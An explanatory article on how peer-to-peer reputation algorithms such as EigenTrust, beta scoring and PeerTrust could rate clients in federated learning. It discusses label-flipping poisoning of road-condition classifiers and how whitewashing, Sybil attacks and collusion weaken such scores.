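# Peer-to-peer reputation systems as a model for rating clients in federated learning, and how whitewashing and collusion defeat them

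## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the idea of a reputation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the devices holding them. Each device, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends an update to a central server. The update contains the changed parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's answers. The server averages the updates into the next version of the model. This protects private data, but it also lets any client damage the shared model. A client can do so by training on falsified data or by falsifying the parameters themselves, and researchers call both poisoning.

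One defence against poisoned updates comes from the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, whose designers had to protect users from strangers handing out bad files. They gave each participant a score based on its past conduct. A federated server can likewise score each client, lowering the score after a suspect update, raising it after a good one, and excluding clients whose scores fall too far. In file-sharing networks, a participant with a ruined score could leave and return under a new name, which is called whitewashing, and several participants could collude to make the scores misleading. How well the defence withstands these attacks in federated learning depends a good deal on how the training works.

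### One round of training

The running example is a fleet of vehicles whose cameras classify the road surface ahead. A car that recognises standing water before reaching it can slow down and adjust its traction control. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) explains that a single car's photographs make poor training material because one car mostly meets one kind of weather and road, and that collecting every car's photographs in a data centre raises privacy-law problems and makes sending and storing them expensive. The paper's simulated fleet has 100 vehicles and trains for 60 rounds.

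1. The server picks 20 vehicles at random and sends each of them the current model.
2. Each of the 20 trains the model on its own labelled photographs. A single training step replaces the parameters ωₖ of vehicle k with ωₖ − η∇Lₖ(ωₖ, Dₖ). Here Dₖ is the vehicle's set of photographs, Lₖ measures how wrong the model's answers on them are, ∇Lₖ gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The vehicle repeats the step until it has gone through its photographs three times.
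3. Each vehicle sends its new ωₖ to the server over an encrypted channel.
4. The server computes the next shared model as a weighted average, ω = Σ qₖωₖ, and the next round begins.

In the standard method, the weight qₖ grows with the number of training examples a client reports. Liu and Papadimitratos use equal weights, because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by overstating how much data it has. When 30 of the 100 vehicles are malicious, about six of the 20 in a typical round are malicious, and without a defence their updates make up 30% of the average. Each vehicle takes part in about 12 of the 60 rounds, so any record the server keeps of it rests on about a dozen observations.

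The server receives only parameters. Federated learning is used so that the server has no access to the photographs or their labels, which means it cannot check whether a picture labelled "dry" shows a puddle.

### Teaching the model that water is dry

A label-flipping attack exploits this. The malicious vehicle relabels its photographs of "water" as "dry" and then follows the training procedure exactly. It doesn't alter the images or need extra computing power. Other kinds of poisoning take more work. A backdoor attack requires altering images as well as labels, and manipulating the model directly means working on millions of parameters.

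Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, order six road conditions from least to most hazardous: dry, wet, water, fresh snow, melted snow, ice. An attacker who wants to cause accidents relabels conditions as less hazardous ones. If water is classified as dry asphalt, the car keeps its speed on a surface where it may not be able to brake or steer. The reverse error makes the car slow down or perhaps pull over for no reason, which mainly reduces traffic efficiency. Relabelling "uneven" as "smooth" is likewise more dangerous than the reverse.

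Two measures show the damage. Source recall is the share of test images of the attacked class (here, water) that the model still classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of those same images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class (here, dry). In their 2025 simulation, Liu and Papadimitratos used 40 vehicles, eight per round, and plain averaging with no defence. They measured the following percentages for EfficientNet-B1, a compact image-recognition network.

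| Malicious vehicles | Overall accuracy | Source recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 80.2 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 85.4 | 68.0 | 25.1 |
| 30 | 84.4 | 60.1 | 33.2 |
| 40 | 83.4 | 54.8 | 48.6 |

Overall accuracy drops by only three points when 30% of the fleet is malicious, even though the model then classifies a third of all water as "dry". If the six classes are about equally common in the test set, a loss of 20 points in one of them lowers overall accuracy by a little over three points. Someone who watched only overall accuracy could mistake this for ordinary variation. The figures need some caution because source recall and attack success in the last row add up to more than 100%, which is impossible by definition for a single test of a single model. The direction of the effect is still clear, since an attack by 30% of the vehicles raised the success rate on water by an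 average of 38 points across three network designs.

### Why honest vehicles look odd

The server cannot inspect the data, but it can compare the updates with one another. If every vehicle photographed the same mixture of roads, honest updates would resemble each other and poisoned ones might stand apart. But real vehicles photograph different roads. One spends the winter in the mountains and another never leaves a dry city, so their data differ, and so do their honest updates. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) in the papers and "uneven data" here.

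If an honest vehicle has met only dry roads for a month, every training step on its photographs pushes the model towards answering "dry" and away from the other five answers, including "water". A vehicle that relabels water as dry also pushes the model towards "dry" and away from "water". The two updates differ because the second vehicle trains on images that contain water, but the server receives only the parameters, which makes the updates harder to tell apart. Liu and Papadimitratos argue that general-purpose detection methods can easily pass poisoned updates as harmless under these conditions, since legitimate updates vary so much.

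Selecting the most typical update doesn't solve the problem either. A defence called Krum keeps only the update that lies closest to the others. In the 2025 simulation, with 30% of vehicles malicious, source recall on water was 42% with Krum and 60% with plain averaging, which has no defence. Liu and Papadimitratos say this is likely because a model built from one vehicle's update loses the benefit of the other vehicles' data, and because in some rounds Krum chooses a poisoned update.

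A single update is therefore weaker evidence about the vehicle that sent it than a record of many updates. Suppose a test flags 90% of poisoned updates and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. In a round with six malicious vehicles and 14 honest ones, about one flag in five falls on an honest vehicle. If the server excluded vehicles at the first flag, an honest vehicle that took part 12 times would have a 72% chance of exclusion. Counting flags over all 12 rounds works far better, because an honest vehicle can expect about one and a malicious vehicle about eleven. This is the basic case for rating clients, but it holds only if the false flags fall at random, which is not guaranteed when data are uneven. A vehicle that drives only on snow may look odd in every round, and a longer record would then make it look more suspicious even though it is honest.

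### The parts of a reputation system

ENISA's *Reputation-based Systems* (2007), a position paper from the European Union's network security agency, classes reputation as "soft security". Hard security, such as a password check, tries to keep attackers out and fails once they are in, whereas a reputation system lets everyone in and reacts to those who misbehave.

File-sharing networks needed reputation systems because their participants, called peers, were anonymous. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina describe in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* how malicious peers spread worms and answered almost any search with decoy files, and nobody could hold them to account. Blocking the bad files one by one was hopeless because a malicious peer could produce a practically unlimited supply of new ones, so it made more sense to identify the malicious peers.

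Any system that does this has five parts. The table compares these parts in file sharing and federated learning, using EigenTrust, Kamvar and colleagues' algorithm, as the example for the first and FedTrident for the second.

| Part | File-sharing network | Federated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| An identity that lasts | A username that a peer keeps from one download to the next | A credential that links a vehicle's updates across rounds |
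| Evidence about behaviour | Peers' verdicts on the files they downloaded | The server's verdict on each update |
| A rule that turns evidence into a score | A calculation that combines the verdicts of all peers | Points added or taken away after each verdict |
| A way to share scores | Peers compute and pass on scores among themselves | The server keeps all the ratings |
| A use for the scores | Choosing whom to download from | Choosing which vehicles may go on training |

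In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru divide reputation systems differently, separating the formula for the score from how computers calculate it and how it reaches users. For a comparison with federated learning, it helps to treat identity separately as well, because two of the three attacks that matter most here begin with it.

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. It attacks the requirement that identities last. It works only if new identities are easy to get and the newcomer score, which the system gives to an identity with no history, is better than the score the attacker left behind. Because the attack depends on the newcomer score, Hoffman and colleagues locate the weakness in the scoring rule. They single out rules that count only bad behaviour, under which a newcomer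 ranks level with a participant who has behaved well for years.

In a Sybil attack, one attacker runs many identities at the same time. This also exploits an assumption about identity, in this case that each identity belongs to a separate participant. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible, except under assumptions about participants' resources and coordination that no real network meets. A federated server can rely on a central party, and vehicles carry pseudonym certificates, short-lived credentials which prove that a vehicle is enrolled without revealing which vehicle it is. Douceur's result therefore does not by itself rule out a reputation system for federated learning.

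In collusion, several identities, whether or not one attacker owns them all, corrupt the evidence behind reputations by coordinating what they report or do. Where participants score each other, colluders can praise one another ("ballot stuffing" in ENISA's vocabulary) or criticize an honest rival ("bad-mouthing"). In a fleet where only the server gives ratings, colluders cannot rate anyone, so they coordinate their updates instead. The 2025 simulation includes a mild form of this, since all malicious vehicles relabel the same class in the same way.

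An attacker can also combine the three attacks. Someone with no accomplices can use a Sybil attack to create fake identities that collude, then use whitewashing to replace any the system catches.

### Checking a file and judging an update

The second row of the table leaves out a large difference. A user who downloads a song can play it. Kamvar and colleagues let each peer mark a download +1 if it was satisfactory and −1 if, say, the file was inauthentic or someone had tampered with it. The sum of these marks is one peer's score for another. Some marks are mistaken, since an interrupted download may also earn a −1, but the user giving the mark can check the file.

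A server can't check an update directly, as a peer can check a downloaded file by playing it. The update is a very long list of numbers, and if they look unusual, the server has to infer whether the vehicle flipped its labels or drove through snow in February. It makes that judgment with a statistical test, and the test's false alarms and misses carry over into the vehicle's rating.

In a file-sharing network, a peer can usually judge accurately what it received, but it can lie about it to other peers, so an attacker needs to corrupt the reports. In the basic federated design, the server both observes the updates and keeps the score, which removes the problem of false reports. However, the server's own observation may be wrong, and an attacker only needs to send updates that the server's test cannot distinguish from honest ones.

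A server with labelled photographs of its own could narrow the gap. Liu and Papadimitratos include an optional check that measures source recall and attack success on the averaged model, and discards that model if either has worsened too much since the previous round. The check takes extra computing, and because it tests the average of many updates, it does not identify which vehicle sent a bad one. Testing each update separately would help, but an honest vehicle with no photographs of water may well return a model that has become worse at recognising water. The server would still have to work out whether the cause was false labels or a lack of water photographs.

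## How EigenTrust computes a peer's trust score

A peer can judge the peers it has downloaded from, for example by checking whether a song plays, but it has to rely on reports about the others. When Kamvar and colleagues designed EigenTrust in 2003, existing reputation systems either collected the opinions of a few peers, which gave a narrow view, or asked every peer at every search, which congested the network. EigenTrust gives each peer a single score, its global trust, which combines the experiences of peers across the network and which other peers can look up when they need it.

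*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) counts EigenTrust among the "flow models" of reputation, along with PageRank, the web-page ranking method from which EigenTrust takes its central idea. A peer scores high in EigenTrust when high-scoring peers have had good downloads from it, just as a page ranks high in PageRank when high-ranking pages link to it. Each peer's score therefore depends on other peers' scores, and most of the algorithm is a way to find definite values for them.

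### Turning downloads into shares of trust

Peer i rates each download from peer j +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. The sum of these ratings is i's local trust in j, written sᵢⱼ, so twelve good files and two bad ones give sᵢⱼ = 10.

Raw scores would be easy to abuse, since a malicious peer could report a local trust of a million for an accomplice. EigenTrust therefore gives every peer the same total amount of trust to hand out. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each remaining score by the sum of that peer's scores:

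cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

The result, cᵢⱼ, is the share of peer i's trust that goes to peer j. Suppose peer i has a local trust of 30 in peer A, 10 in B and −5 in C, and has never dealt with D. Its share is then 0.75 for A, 0.25 for B, and 0 for both C and D. A lying peer's shares still add up to one, however large the numbers it reports.

This normalisation loses information. C sent bad files and D is a stranger, yet both get zero. The shares are also relative, so if A and B had equal shares, nobody could tell whether both were excellent or both mediocre. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge these losses but accept them because normalised shares reduce the computation in later steps, since a large network never has to rescale all its scores between them.

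EigenTrust's failure to distinguish cheats from strangers matters most for whitewashing, because both have a score of zero. One design aim was that newcomers should gain no advantage from being new. Starting them at zero achieves this, since a proven cheat can't raise its score by returning under another name. But zero is also the lowest possible score, so a cheat that has reached it can keep sending bad files without lowering its score further.

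Fan, Liu and colleagues point out in *EigenTrust++* (2012) that subtracting bad downloads from good ones gives a peer with 20 good downloads and no bad ones the same local trust as a peer with 10,000 good and 9,980 bad. They propose using the proportion of good downloads instead, which gives 1 for the first peer and about 0.5 for the second. However, their rule gives zero only if every download was bad, so a peer that cheats nine times out of ten still gets 0.1, whereas subtraction would give it zero.

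A variant in Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, subtracts bad downloads from good ones and divides the result by the total. It gives Fan and colleagues' two records scores of 1 and 0.001. The peer that cheats nine times out of ten gets −0.8, which normalisation changes to zero. This seems the better repair, but under either formula, if neither peer has any bad downloads, one with a single good download scores the same as one with twenty. The next section explains beta scores, which deal with short records.

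### Combining the opinions of all peers

Peer i has never downloaded from D, but it can ask A and B about D and weight each peer's answer by how much it trusts that peer. If A gives D a share of 0.2 and B gives D a share of 0.4, peer i's indirect trust in D is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25. In general, peer i's indirect trust in peer k is tᵢₖ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼcⱼₖ.

A and B can also ask the peers they trust, and each round brings in peers one step further away. If trust can circulate through the whole network, every peer arrives at the same list of scores after enough rounds. This list, the global trust, is the principal left eigenvector of the table of shares, which gives the algorithm its name.

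Trust doesn't always circulate. A peer that trusts nobody has no shares to pass on, and if a few peers trust only one another, trust flows into their group and never leaves it. EigenTrust handles both cases with pre-trusted peers, which the network assumes to be honest. They might be its designers and first users, who have the least reason to wreck what they built. A peer with no good opinion of anyone counts as trusting the pre-trusted peers, and part of every other peer's trust returns to them at each step. The scores then satisfy

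t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

where the symbols mean the following.

- t is the list of global trust scores, one for each peer. They add up to one.
- C is the table of shares, with peer i's shares in row i. The raised T swaps rows and columns, so that the multiplication adds up the trust each peer receives.
- p says how the returning trust is divided. With three pre-trusted peers, each of them has 1/3 and everyone else has 0.
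- a is a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of trust that returns to the pre-trusted peers at each step.

The unknown t appears on both sides of the equation because a peer's score depends on the scores of the peers that rate it. The network starts with t = p, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the new t, and repeats until the scores hardly change.

You can also think of the formula as describing someone wandering through the network in search of reputable peers. At each peer, the wanderer jumps to a pre-trusted peer with probability a, which provides a way out of a closed group. Otherwise, the wanderer chooses the next peer according to the current peer's trust shares, so if A has a share of 0.75, the wanderer goes to A three times out of four. A peer's global trust is the proportion of time the wanderer spends there in the long run.

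They also make the choice of pre-trusted peers critical, since a malicious one would receive returned trust at every step and could pass it on to colluding peers. Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing very few and leave how to choose them to later research.

### A network of three peers

Take a pre-trusted peer P, an ordinary good peer G and a malicious peer M, with a = 0.2. P has had good downloads only from G, so it gives G all its trust. G's local trust is 9 in P and 1 in M, which makes shares of 0.9 and 0.1. M trusts nobody, so its trust goes to P. Each pass of the calculation then applies three rules:

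- new P = 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.9 × old G + old M)
- new G = 0.8 × old P
- new M = 0.8 × 0.1 × old G

At the start, P holds all the trust. In the first pass, 0.8 of it moves to G and 0.2 returns to P. In the second pass, G passes 0.576 of its 0.8 to P and 0.064 to M, while P passes 0.16 of its 0.2 to G. As before, 0.2 of the total returns to P.

| Pass | P | G | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
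| 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.160 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.366 | 0.621 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.412 | 0.036 |
| Final | 0.536 | 0.429 | 0.034 |

The scores swing at first because P and G pass most of the trust back and forth, but each swing is about 30% smaller than the last. One can check the final row without any passes. G must equal 0.8 × P and M must equal 0.08 × G, so the three scores add up to 1.864 × P. They must also add up to 1, so P is 0.536.

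M's score of 0.034 comes entirely from G's local trust of 1 in M. One more bad file from M to G would reduce that trust to zero, and the final scores would become 0.556, 0.444 and 0. But G's local trust in M is also 1 if M has sent it 500 good files and 499 bad ones, so M can send many bad files and keep its score as long as it has sent G one more good file than bad.

The number of passes a real network needs depends partly on *a*. *Jordan Canonical Form of the Google Matrix*, a paper on computing PageRank, explains that the error after *k* passes shrinks in proportion to *c*ᵏ, where *c* corresponds to 1 − *a* in EigenTrust and is usually 0.85 for web pages. A larger *a* therefore speeds up the calculation, but it also gives the choice of pre-trusted peers more influence over the result, and at *a* = 1 nobody's downloads would count.

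Kamvar and colleagues don't give the value of a in their simulations. They report that the scores of 1,000 peers settled in fewer than ten passes. Wu and Konstantinidis ran EigenTrust on ratings from two Bitcoin trading sites with several thousand members each. They needed 47 passes, though they continued until the remaining change was below one millionth. The 47 passes took 0.29 seconds, so the computation is fast either way.

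### Score managers

The calculation so far needs one computer that holds the whole table of shares, as a federated server could. File-sharing networks had no such computer, and Kamvar and colleagues wanted the peers to police themselves, so they divided the work among them. A peer's score depends only on the peers that have downloaded from it, which are usually few. Each of these multiplies its own current score by the share it gives the peer and sends the result. Adding up the results completes one pass.

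A peer could do this addition itself, but a malicious one would inflate the total. EigenTrust therefore assigns the job to other peers, called score managers. A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but unpredictable number, maps the peer's identifier (such as its internet address and port) to a point in an abstract space. The network divides this space among its members, and the peer responsible for that point becomes a score manager. Several hash functions give each peer several managers. Anyone who knows the peer's identifier can find its managers, ask them for the score, and take the majority answer if they differ.

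Peers can't choose their position in the space, so a malicious peer can't arrange to manage its own score. It also can't find out whose score it is managing, which makes it hard to favour a colluding peer. When a manager leaves the network, a neighbour in the space takes over its records.

The vote works only while malicious peers are a fairly small minority. If each peer has three managers and 10% of all peers are malicious, about 3% of peers will have at least two malicious managers. If 40% are malicious, that rises to 35%. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a coordinated group of more than 40% of the network could influence the scores, but their simulations assume that every score is computed correctly, so they don't test this risk.

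### Choosing whom to download from

When several peers offer the same file, always choosing the one with the highest score can concentrate downloads on a single peer. Kamvar and colleagues tested this policy in a network of 20 good peers. One peer gained an early lead, which brought it more downloads and therefore more trust, and it was on its way to serving virtually every request it could answer. A different peer took the lead in each run, so the lead came from luck rather than better files.

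Peers therefore chose a download source at random, with probability proportional to its global trust. If G and M from the example both offer a file, M's chance is 0.034 out of 0.463, or about 7%. Under this policy, the peer that had dominated one of the earlier runs handled only 8% of downloads, and the network kept out bad files just as well.

Choosing peers only in proportion to their trust would shut out newcomers, because a peer with zero trust would never be chosen and so could never earn any. EigenTrust therefore reserves 10% of choices for peers with zero trust. Kamvar and colleagues chose that figure from experience, as a compromise between giving newcomers a chance and limiting downloads from cheats. EigenTrust can't reserve these choices for newcomers alone, because normalisation gives cheats and strangers the same score. An attacker can therefore take over the reserved choices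 by creating new identities in bulk. Kamvar and colleagues call this attack threat model E, and it is covered in the section on returning under a new identity.

A peer may also mix the global score with its own experience, using t_personal = dt + (1 − d)c, where c is its own list of shares and d is a number between 0 and 1. A source that serves everyone else well but has cheated this peer then gets a lower personal score.

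### The simulated network and three kinds of attacker

Kamvar and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated network with 60 ordinary good peers, three pre-trusted peers and, in the standard setting, 42 malicious ones. Requests for files travelled from neighbour to neighbour for up to seven steps. Good peers shared files from some of 20 content categories, were online for varying amounts of time, and sent a bad file by mistake in 5% of cases. A downloader that received a bad file tried the remaining sources until it got a good one. The network recalculated global trust after every 50 rounds of requests. Each experiment consisted of 30 such periods, and the results are averages of five experiments. For comparison, they also ran the simulation with peers choosing their sources at random.

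The attackers have considerable advantages. On joining, they connect to the ten best-connected peers to see as many requests as possible, and they answer the most popular fifth of those requests. But the pre-trusted peers are always online and honest, which a real network could not be sure of.

In threat model A, the malicious peers act alone. They send only bad files, and they give high ratings to peers that sent them bad files and low ratings to peers that sent good ones. Kamvar and colleagues raised the proportion of malicious peers from zero to 70% in steps of ten points. With EigenTrust, about 10% of downloads were bad. When peers chose download sources at random and 40% of peers were malicious, about 87% of downloads were bad. That is far more than 40% because malicious peers are well placed to answer requests.

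Kamvar and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 10% to mistakes by good peers, which account for 5% even when no malicious peers are present. The reserve for peers with zero trust probably explains much of the rest. If every reserved choice fell on a cheat and every other choice on a good peer, 14.5% of downloads would be bad, so one would expect around 10% if cheats get only some of the reserved choices. Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment in their own simulator and found almost the same figures.

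In threat model C, 20 malicious peers send good files part of the time and vouch for one another. The simulation also has 53 good peers, including the three pre-trusted ones. Bad files peaked at 28% of downloads, when the malicious peers sent good files half the time.

The peak lies there because local trust subtracts bad files from good ones. A peer that sends more bad files than good ones eventually has a local trust of zero with everyone it deals with. When about half its files are bad, it keeps a positive local trust with some of its partners and sends as many bad files as it can without losing that trust. If it sends a larger share of good files, its trust is safe, but it sends fewer bad ones.

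Kamvar and colleagues argue that the attack also requires malicious peers to supply many good files, which an attacker trying to stop people from sharing music would want to avoid. In one measurement, malicious peers that sent good files 30% of the time supplied 1,850 good downloads to place 5,000 bad ones. Once the proportion of good files rises above 20%, they must supply more than one additional good download for each additional bad one.

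This argument depends on what the attacker wants. A vehicle that aims to teach the road-condition model to classify wet roads as dry loses little by sending honest updates in half its rounds, since it has ordinary photographs and would have to do the training anyway. Alternating between good and bad behaviour therefore probably takes less extra effort in a federated fleet than in a file-sharing network, although the honest updates partly undo the damage. The scores offer limited protection against this strategy. When Fan and colleagues simulated malicious peers that sent good files 90% of the time, the ones they tracked ended up with higher global trust than the good peers, partly because the malicious peers rated each other highly.

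In threat model F, a peer sends a virus in one of every hundred downloads and the genuine file in the other 99. Kamvar and colleagues say that EigenTrust doesn't address this. If victims notice the virus and mark it down, a hundred downloads give this peer a local trust of 99 − 1 = 98. A good peer, which makes mistakes 5% of the time in the simulation, earns 95 − 5 = 90. The virus spreader scores higher than the honest peer because each download counts as one point, whatever harm it does.

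In 2003 this gap was tolerable because people used these networks mainly for music and films and rarely for programs. It may be tolerable in federated learning too. An infected file does its full harm to the recipient, but the server averages a poisoned update with many others. A vehicle that takes part in only a dozen rounds can also hardly limit itself to poisoning one round in a hundred.

### Whether good suppliers are honest raters

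In EigenTrust, a peer's global trust score determines both how often others download from it and how much its ratings of others count. Kamvar and colleagues justify this by transitive trust, the idea that peers who are honest about the files they provide are likely to be honest in their ratings too. If that is wrong, the algorithm gives the most weight to the ratings of peers who have only shown that they provide good files.

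Jøsang's *Trust and Reputation Systems* (2007) distinguishes functional trust from referral trust. Functional trust is the belief that someone does a job well, such as repairing a car. Referral trust is the belief that someone is good at recommending others who do it. A person may deserve either without the other, and trust passes along a chain only under certain conditions. If Alice trusts Bob as a babysitter and Bob trusts Eric as a mechanic, it doesn't follow that Alice should trust Eric with her child or even her car. To trust Eric with her car on Bob's recommendation, she needs referral trust in Bob about mechanics. EigenTrust doesn't score referral trust separately but infers it from the files a peer has sent.

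Fan and colleagues tested what happens when the inference fails by having good peers supply good files but give dishonest ratings some of the time. Bad downloads increased quickly as the share of dishonest ratings rose from 10% to 40%. At 40%, EigenTrust produced more bad downloads than choosing sources at random when between 10% and 30% of peers were malicious. When more than 30% were malicious, it was only slightly better than random choice.

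Good peers that lie in four out of ten ratings are an extreme case, but a mistaken rating affects the calculation exactly as a dishonest one does. Mistakes should be rare in file sharing. Error rates this high are easier to imagine in a federated network where vehicles rate one another's updates with an unreliable statistical test, and honest vehicles could then do the same damage as liars.

The assumption that peers who perform well also judge well may hold for some qualities and not others. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses EigenTrust to measure how well language models live up to a written set of values. Models answer everyday questions, other models judge which of two answers fits the values better, and the algorithm gives more weight to judges that score well themselves. In one experiment, eight models produced about 30,000 comparisons for each set of values. Chang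 and colleagues note that kind models are probably better judges of kindness, but that plainspoken models may be no better than others at judging plainspokenness. By the same reasoning, a vehicle with excellent photographs of snow isn't necessarily a good judge of another vehicle's photographs of rain.

Peers also lose no reputation for making bad recommendations. In the three-peer example, M's trust comes entirely from G's share of 0.1. If P followed that recommendation and received a virus, P's local trust in M would fall below zero, but G's score would not drop. Wu and Konstantinidis regard this lack of accountability as a general fault of such systems. Their alternative, RepuLink, records endorsements separately from experiences, which roughly matches Jøsang's distinction. When a peer misbehaves, its endorsers lose reputation, the endorsers of those endorsers lose somewhat less, and so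 on up the chain.

Wu and Konstantinidis compared EigenTrust with RepuLink on two Bitcoin trading sites, where members rate one another from −10 to 10. They measured the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen member of high standing above one of low standing, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system 1. EigenTrust scored 0.75 on one site and 0.67 on the other, while RepuLink scored 0.83 and 0.84. RepuLink used only the ratings in that comparison, so its lead can't come from penalising endorsers. RepuLink also scored higher in a second comparison that included endorsements, with 0.81 against 0.68 and 0.85 against 0.76, but Wu and Konstantinidis had to take the endorsements from Epinions, an unrelated consumer review site. They also derived each member's true standing from the same ratings and endorsements, so the figures measure how well a system's scores agree with the members'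 recorded opinions, and members who had deceived everyone would count as reputable.

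## Other peer-to-peer rules for scoring past behaviour

Scoring peers by their share of good downloads gives a short perfect record as much credit as a long one. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, avoid this by adding one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad outcome to every record. A peer with r good outcomes and s bad ones scores

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

One good download then gives 0.67 and twenty give 0.95. A stranger gets 0.5, halfway between the worst and best possible scores.

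The formula assumes that a peer delivers good files at some fixed rate, and that before any downloads every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After r good and s bad outcomes, a beta distribution describes how likely each rate is, and the formula gives the mean of that distribution. The score therefore estimates the chance that the next download will be good, which is 0.8 after seven good outcomes and one bad one.

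Plain beta counting, like EigenTrust, counts every bad download equally. It therefore ranks a peer that sends one virus in a hundred downloads (0.98) above an honest peer with 95 good downloads and five bad ones (0.94). But Jøsang and Ismail allow a single outcome to add any amount to r or s. If a virus is detected and adds 50 to s, the spreader's score drops to 0.66.

### Letting old outcomes fade

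A long good record can protect a peer that has turned bad. After 100 good outcomes and then ten bad ones, the formula still gives 0.90. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1, whenever a new outcome arrives. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, use a version of this rule for federated learning without a central server. They keep a count a of good outcomes and a count b of bad ones, both starting at 1, and update them as follows:

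- new a = λ × old a + o
- new b = λ × old b + (1 − o)
- rating = a / (a + b)

Here o is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and the ageing factor λ is 0.95. In the table, a client sends ten good updates and then three bad ones.

| Stage | a | b | Rating | Uncertainty, 1/(a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After ten good outcomes | 8.62 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
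| After three bad outcomes | 7.39 | 3.37 | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The client would need 22 more good outcomes to get back to 0.94. In the longer example, where ten bad outcomes follow 100 good ones, the rating falls to 0.60 with ageing and 0.90 without it.

In Jøsang and Ismail's original rule, the two imaginary outcomes always keep their full weight. The same history then gives scores of 0.90 and 0.67 instead of 0.94 and 0.69, and even a client with a perfect record can't score above about 0.95.

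The counts also give an uncertainty, shown in the last column of the table, which distinguishes clients with similar ratings. A newcomer has a rating of 0.5, and a client that alternated between good and bad for 20 rounds has roughly the same. Their uncertainties are 0.50 and 0.07, so a server can treat the first as unknown and the second as unreliable. Jia and colleagues bar any client with an uncertainty above 0.1 from sensitive tasks, whatever its rating. They equate this with fewer than ten interactions, but because old outcomes fade, a client needs twelve to get below the limit. In the simulated fleet, each vehicle takes part in about 12 rounds, so a typical vehicle would qualify only at the end of training.

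### Deciding whose ratings to believe

Counting works well as long as the outcomes are real. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men nearly sold a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned through honest sales and by praising each other.

If many peers report on the same target, the beta system can add up their counts or first discount each report according to the reporter's own record. With discounting, a good report from a peer with five good outcomes and no bad ones adds 0.63 to the target's r. The same report adds 0.29 if the reporter has three good outcomes and three bad ones, and nothing if the reporter is a stranger, so an attacker gains nothing from the praise of new identities. Discounting would not have stopped the two eBay sellers, because their honest sales would have given their praise weight.

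Xiong and Liu, in *PeerTrust* (2004), make the reporter's credibility a separate term. In its basic form, their score for peer u is a weighted average:

T(u) = Σᵢ S(u, i) × Cr(vᵢ) / Σᵢ Cr(vᵢ)

S(u, i) is the satisfaction, from 0 to 1, that u's partner vᵢ reported after u's i-th transaction, and Cr(vᵢ) is that partner's credibility. The full formula can also give large transactions more weight, so that a seller can't build a reputation on cheap goods and then cheat on an expensive one. It can add a bonus for peers that submit ratings, since many don't.

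Xiong and Liu tried two measures of credibility. One is the reporter's own trust score, which rests on the same assumption as EigenTrust, that good suppliers are honest raters. The other ignores how well the reporter serves people and looks at how far its past ratings agree with those of the peer doing the calculation, here called the observer:

Sim(v, w) = 1 − √( Σₓ (v's average rating of x − w's average rating of x)² / n )

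The sum covers the n peers that both the reporter v and the observer w have dealt with. Suppose the observer wants to know about a stranger, and two reporters disagree.

| | Rating of peer 1 | Rating of peer 2 | Rating of peer 3 | Similarity to observer | Rating of the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Reporter A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Reporter B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

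A plain average would give the stranger 0.6. Weighting by similarity gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28. B's rating has a weight of only 0.1 because B praised a peer that cheated the observer and criticised two that didn't. An observer who shared B's tastes or accomplices would reach a different score for the same stranger.

Xiong and Liu compared weighting by trust with weighting by similarity in a simulated community of 128 peers, a quarter of them malicious by default. When malicious peers lied independently, weighting by trust worked until they made up half the community. Beyond that point it failed completely, identifying good peers as bad and bad peers as good. When malicious peers colluded by inventing transactions with each other and rating them highly, weighting by trust failed even with a few colluders. Peers that chose the most trusted partner then had no successful transactions,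 a worse result than choosing at random. Weighting by similarity worked in both cases.

That result depends on observers and reporters having dealt with many of the same peers. In the simulation, each peer took part in about 100 transactions with random partners, so any two peers had nearly 40 partners in common. In a network of 10,000, the same amount of activity would leave them with about one, which is too few to measure similarity reliably. The simulated colluders could also be detected because they gave bad ratings to everyone outside their group. If they had rated outsiders honestly and lied only about each other, their ratings would have closely matched an honest observer's.

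### Spreading scores by gossip

PeerTrust stores its ratings at designated peers, which others find through a hash function, much as EigenTrust does with its score managers. Popular networks such as Gnutella had no such addressing scheme. *Gossip-based Reputation Aggregation for Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Zhou and Hwang, 2007) presents GossipTrust, which works without one because peers compute scores by passing numbers to randomly chosen peers.

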